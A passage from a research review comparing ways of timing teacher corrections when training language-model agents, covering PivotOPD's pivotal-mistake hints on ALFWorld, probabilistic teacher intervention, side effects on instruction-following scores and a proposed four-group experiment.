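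*PivotOPD* (He, Chang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study for agents. It uses ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks in which a program can calculate the shortest remaining route to the goal. It defines a *pivotal mistake* as an action that lengthens or blocks that route. Of 262 failed runs by three models, 155 contained a pivotal mistake, typically around turn 8 to 12 of 30.

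He and colleagues then replayed 72 of these failures. Without help, the model succeeded 8% of the time. Replacing the pivotal mistake with the right action raised this to 59%. Leaving the mistake in place but supplying the right action for the next two turns worked almost as well, at 58%. A single right action at a random later turn gave only 17%. Timing matters for rescuing a run, but these replays don't show what a model would learn from each correction.

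He and colleagues also found that a form of on-policy distillation, which trained the student on every turn, cut the overall failure rate from 79% to 56% of tasks, but failures involving a pivotal mistake fell only from 51% to 49%. Where it had made pivotal mistakes, the student learned to avoid its old action but still almost never chose the right one.

In PivotOPD, a teacher reads each finished run, picks out likely mistakes and names a better action for each. The student trains to prefer that action, and also practises recovering during the next turn or two. When the researchers replayed 72 mistakes, the trained 8-billion-parameter student recovered 72.7% of the time, up from 8.3% before training. A student trained without the recovery practice recovered 45.8% of the time.

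Correcting agents at failures requires finding their mistakes. In about 78% of failed runs with a pivotal mistake, at least one of the teacher's picks was within one turn of the first such mistake. But *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents and found that faults often entered before the step people had labelled decisive. A failure trigger for agents could therefore act late, as a human driver does.

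Agents can also get better at recovering from errors without anyone adding corrections to their training. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), models continued from the same 191 histories, each containing a failed tool call. A model trained with reinforcement learning fixed the call in its next action 41.4% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the original model.

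### Existing comparisons of random and triggered help

He and colleagues came closest to a direct test when they moved PivotOPD's hints to random turns and kept the overall budget the same. A 1.7-billion-parameter student succeeded on 62.6% of ALFWorld tasks with random hints, compared with 73.7% when the hints were at detected mistakes. Reinforcement learning without hints reached 42.7%, so random hints seem to have helped too.

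However, the random version used "the same hints", which suggests that some of them named actions that didn't fit the turns they were moved to. For example, a hint to heat an egg doesn't help an agent that hasn't found the egg yet. The 11-point gap may therefore reflect unsuitable hints as well as their timing.

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Teacher Intervention for Agentic On-Policy Distillation*, combine chance with a trigger. At each turn, their system estimates how much the student's proposed response departs from what the teacher would write, as a number s. The teacher then replaces the response with probability

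s / (1 + s).

The teacher steps in 20% of the time when s is 0.25 and 80% of the time when s is 4, so it sometimes acts when the student is doing well and sometimes stays out when the student is doing badly. This probabilistic rule beat every fixed threshold the researchers tried. On ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments, it scored 27.5%, compared with 23.2% for the best threshold.

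They also compared four methods with the same number of teacher interventions:

| When the teacher acts | ALFWorld, average of six task types | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| When it detects a failing run (Relay-OPD) | 46.3% | 14.6% |
| At random, less often as training goes on (Guided-OPD) | 50.7% | 13.1% |
| At strong disagreement, if the help improves later turns (FutureBridge-OPD) | 58.7% | 18.7% |
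| At random, more often when disagreement is high | 62.7% | 24.2% |

On ALFWorld, giving help at random points worked better than one trigger and worse than another. The methods also differ in how long the teacher stays in control and how the student learns from the teacher, so the differences in the table can't be attributed to timing alone.

### What happens when nothing has gone wrong

None of these training studies reports a separate score for turns without a mistake. The nearest evidence is a test of general skills by Liu and colleagues, who checked whether their 1.7-billion-parameter student could still follow precise instructions after agent training. Its score on the IFEval benchmark rose from 71.3 to 74.3, but fell to 65.7 in a version trained with a loss closer to directly copying the teacher's text. Lauffer and colleagues and Li and colleagues both train by copying, so their students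 could have suffered the same side effect, but they report results only for software tasks.

*MobileLLM-R2* shows a similar pattern. Its IFEval score fell from 68.6 to 52.5 after training on demonstrations of agent tasks and reasoning, then recovered to 67.1 after distillation on the student's own runs.

PivotOPD may also have weakened a skill the student already had. Before training, the 1.7-billion-parameter student completed 60.2% of tasks such as examining an alarm clock under a lamp, but less than 7% of each of the other five types. After PivotOPD, it completed 55.9% of the lamp tasks, compared with 78.6% after training with randomly placed hints. This is only one task type, and reinforcement learning alone lowered the score to 44.1%, so the placement of the hints may not be the cause.

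Interrupting an agent that is doing well can also cause failures directly. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) found that interventions during use, without any retraining, made agents that usually succeeded worse and gave modest gains to agents that usually failed. For example, if interventions rescued 30% of runs that would have failed and derailed 10% of those that would have succeeded, an agent with a 50% success rate would gain 10 percentage points, and one with a 90% success rate would lose 6.

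### An experiment that would settle it

Random and failure-triggered corrections may produce similar data for a weak student. Suppose every run lasts 30 turns and the student makes an unrecovered mistake at turn 10. About two thirds of random handovers would come after the mistake, and in those the teacher would demonstrate a recovery. But if only 5% of runs contain such a mistake, 1,000 random handovers would supply only about 33 recoveries. The choice therefore matters more as the student improves, and a fair experiment should include both a strong student and a weak one.

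The experiment could train four copies of each student:

| Group | Where the teacher takes over |
|---|---|
| Random | At any turn of any run |
| Failure | Just after a detected mistake |
| Matched | At the same turn numbers as the failure group, but in runs without a detected mistake |
| Mixed | Half random, half just after a mistake |

The matched group would separate the effect of a mistake from the effect of being late in a run. All four groups would need the same teacher, the same amount of teacher-written text and the same share of complete demonstrations. The teacher would have to write a new action for every chosen state, to avoid the mismatched hints in He and colleagues' test. Any filter for successful runs should be the same for every group, and the experiment should also be run without a filter.

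The researchers would then start each trained student from histories without a mistake, from histories that end in a mistake, and from the beginning of new tasks. For runs that start from histories without a mistake, they should also count wasted turns, such as rechecking a correct file or undoing a good edit, because a student trained only at failures might pick up these habits and still finish the task.

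The differences could be small. Lauffer and colleagues' main gain was four percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size, between 36% and 40%, the researchers would need about 2,300 independent attempts per student, more than four times the number of issues in SWE-bench Verified.
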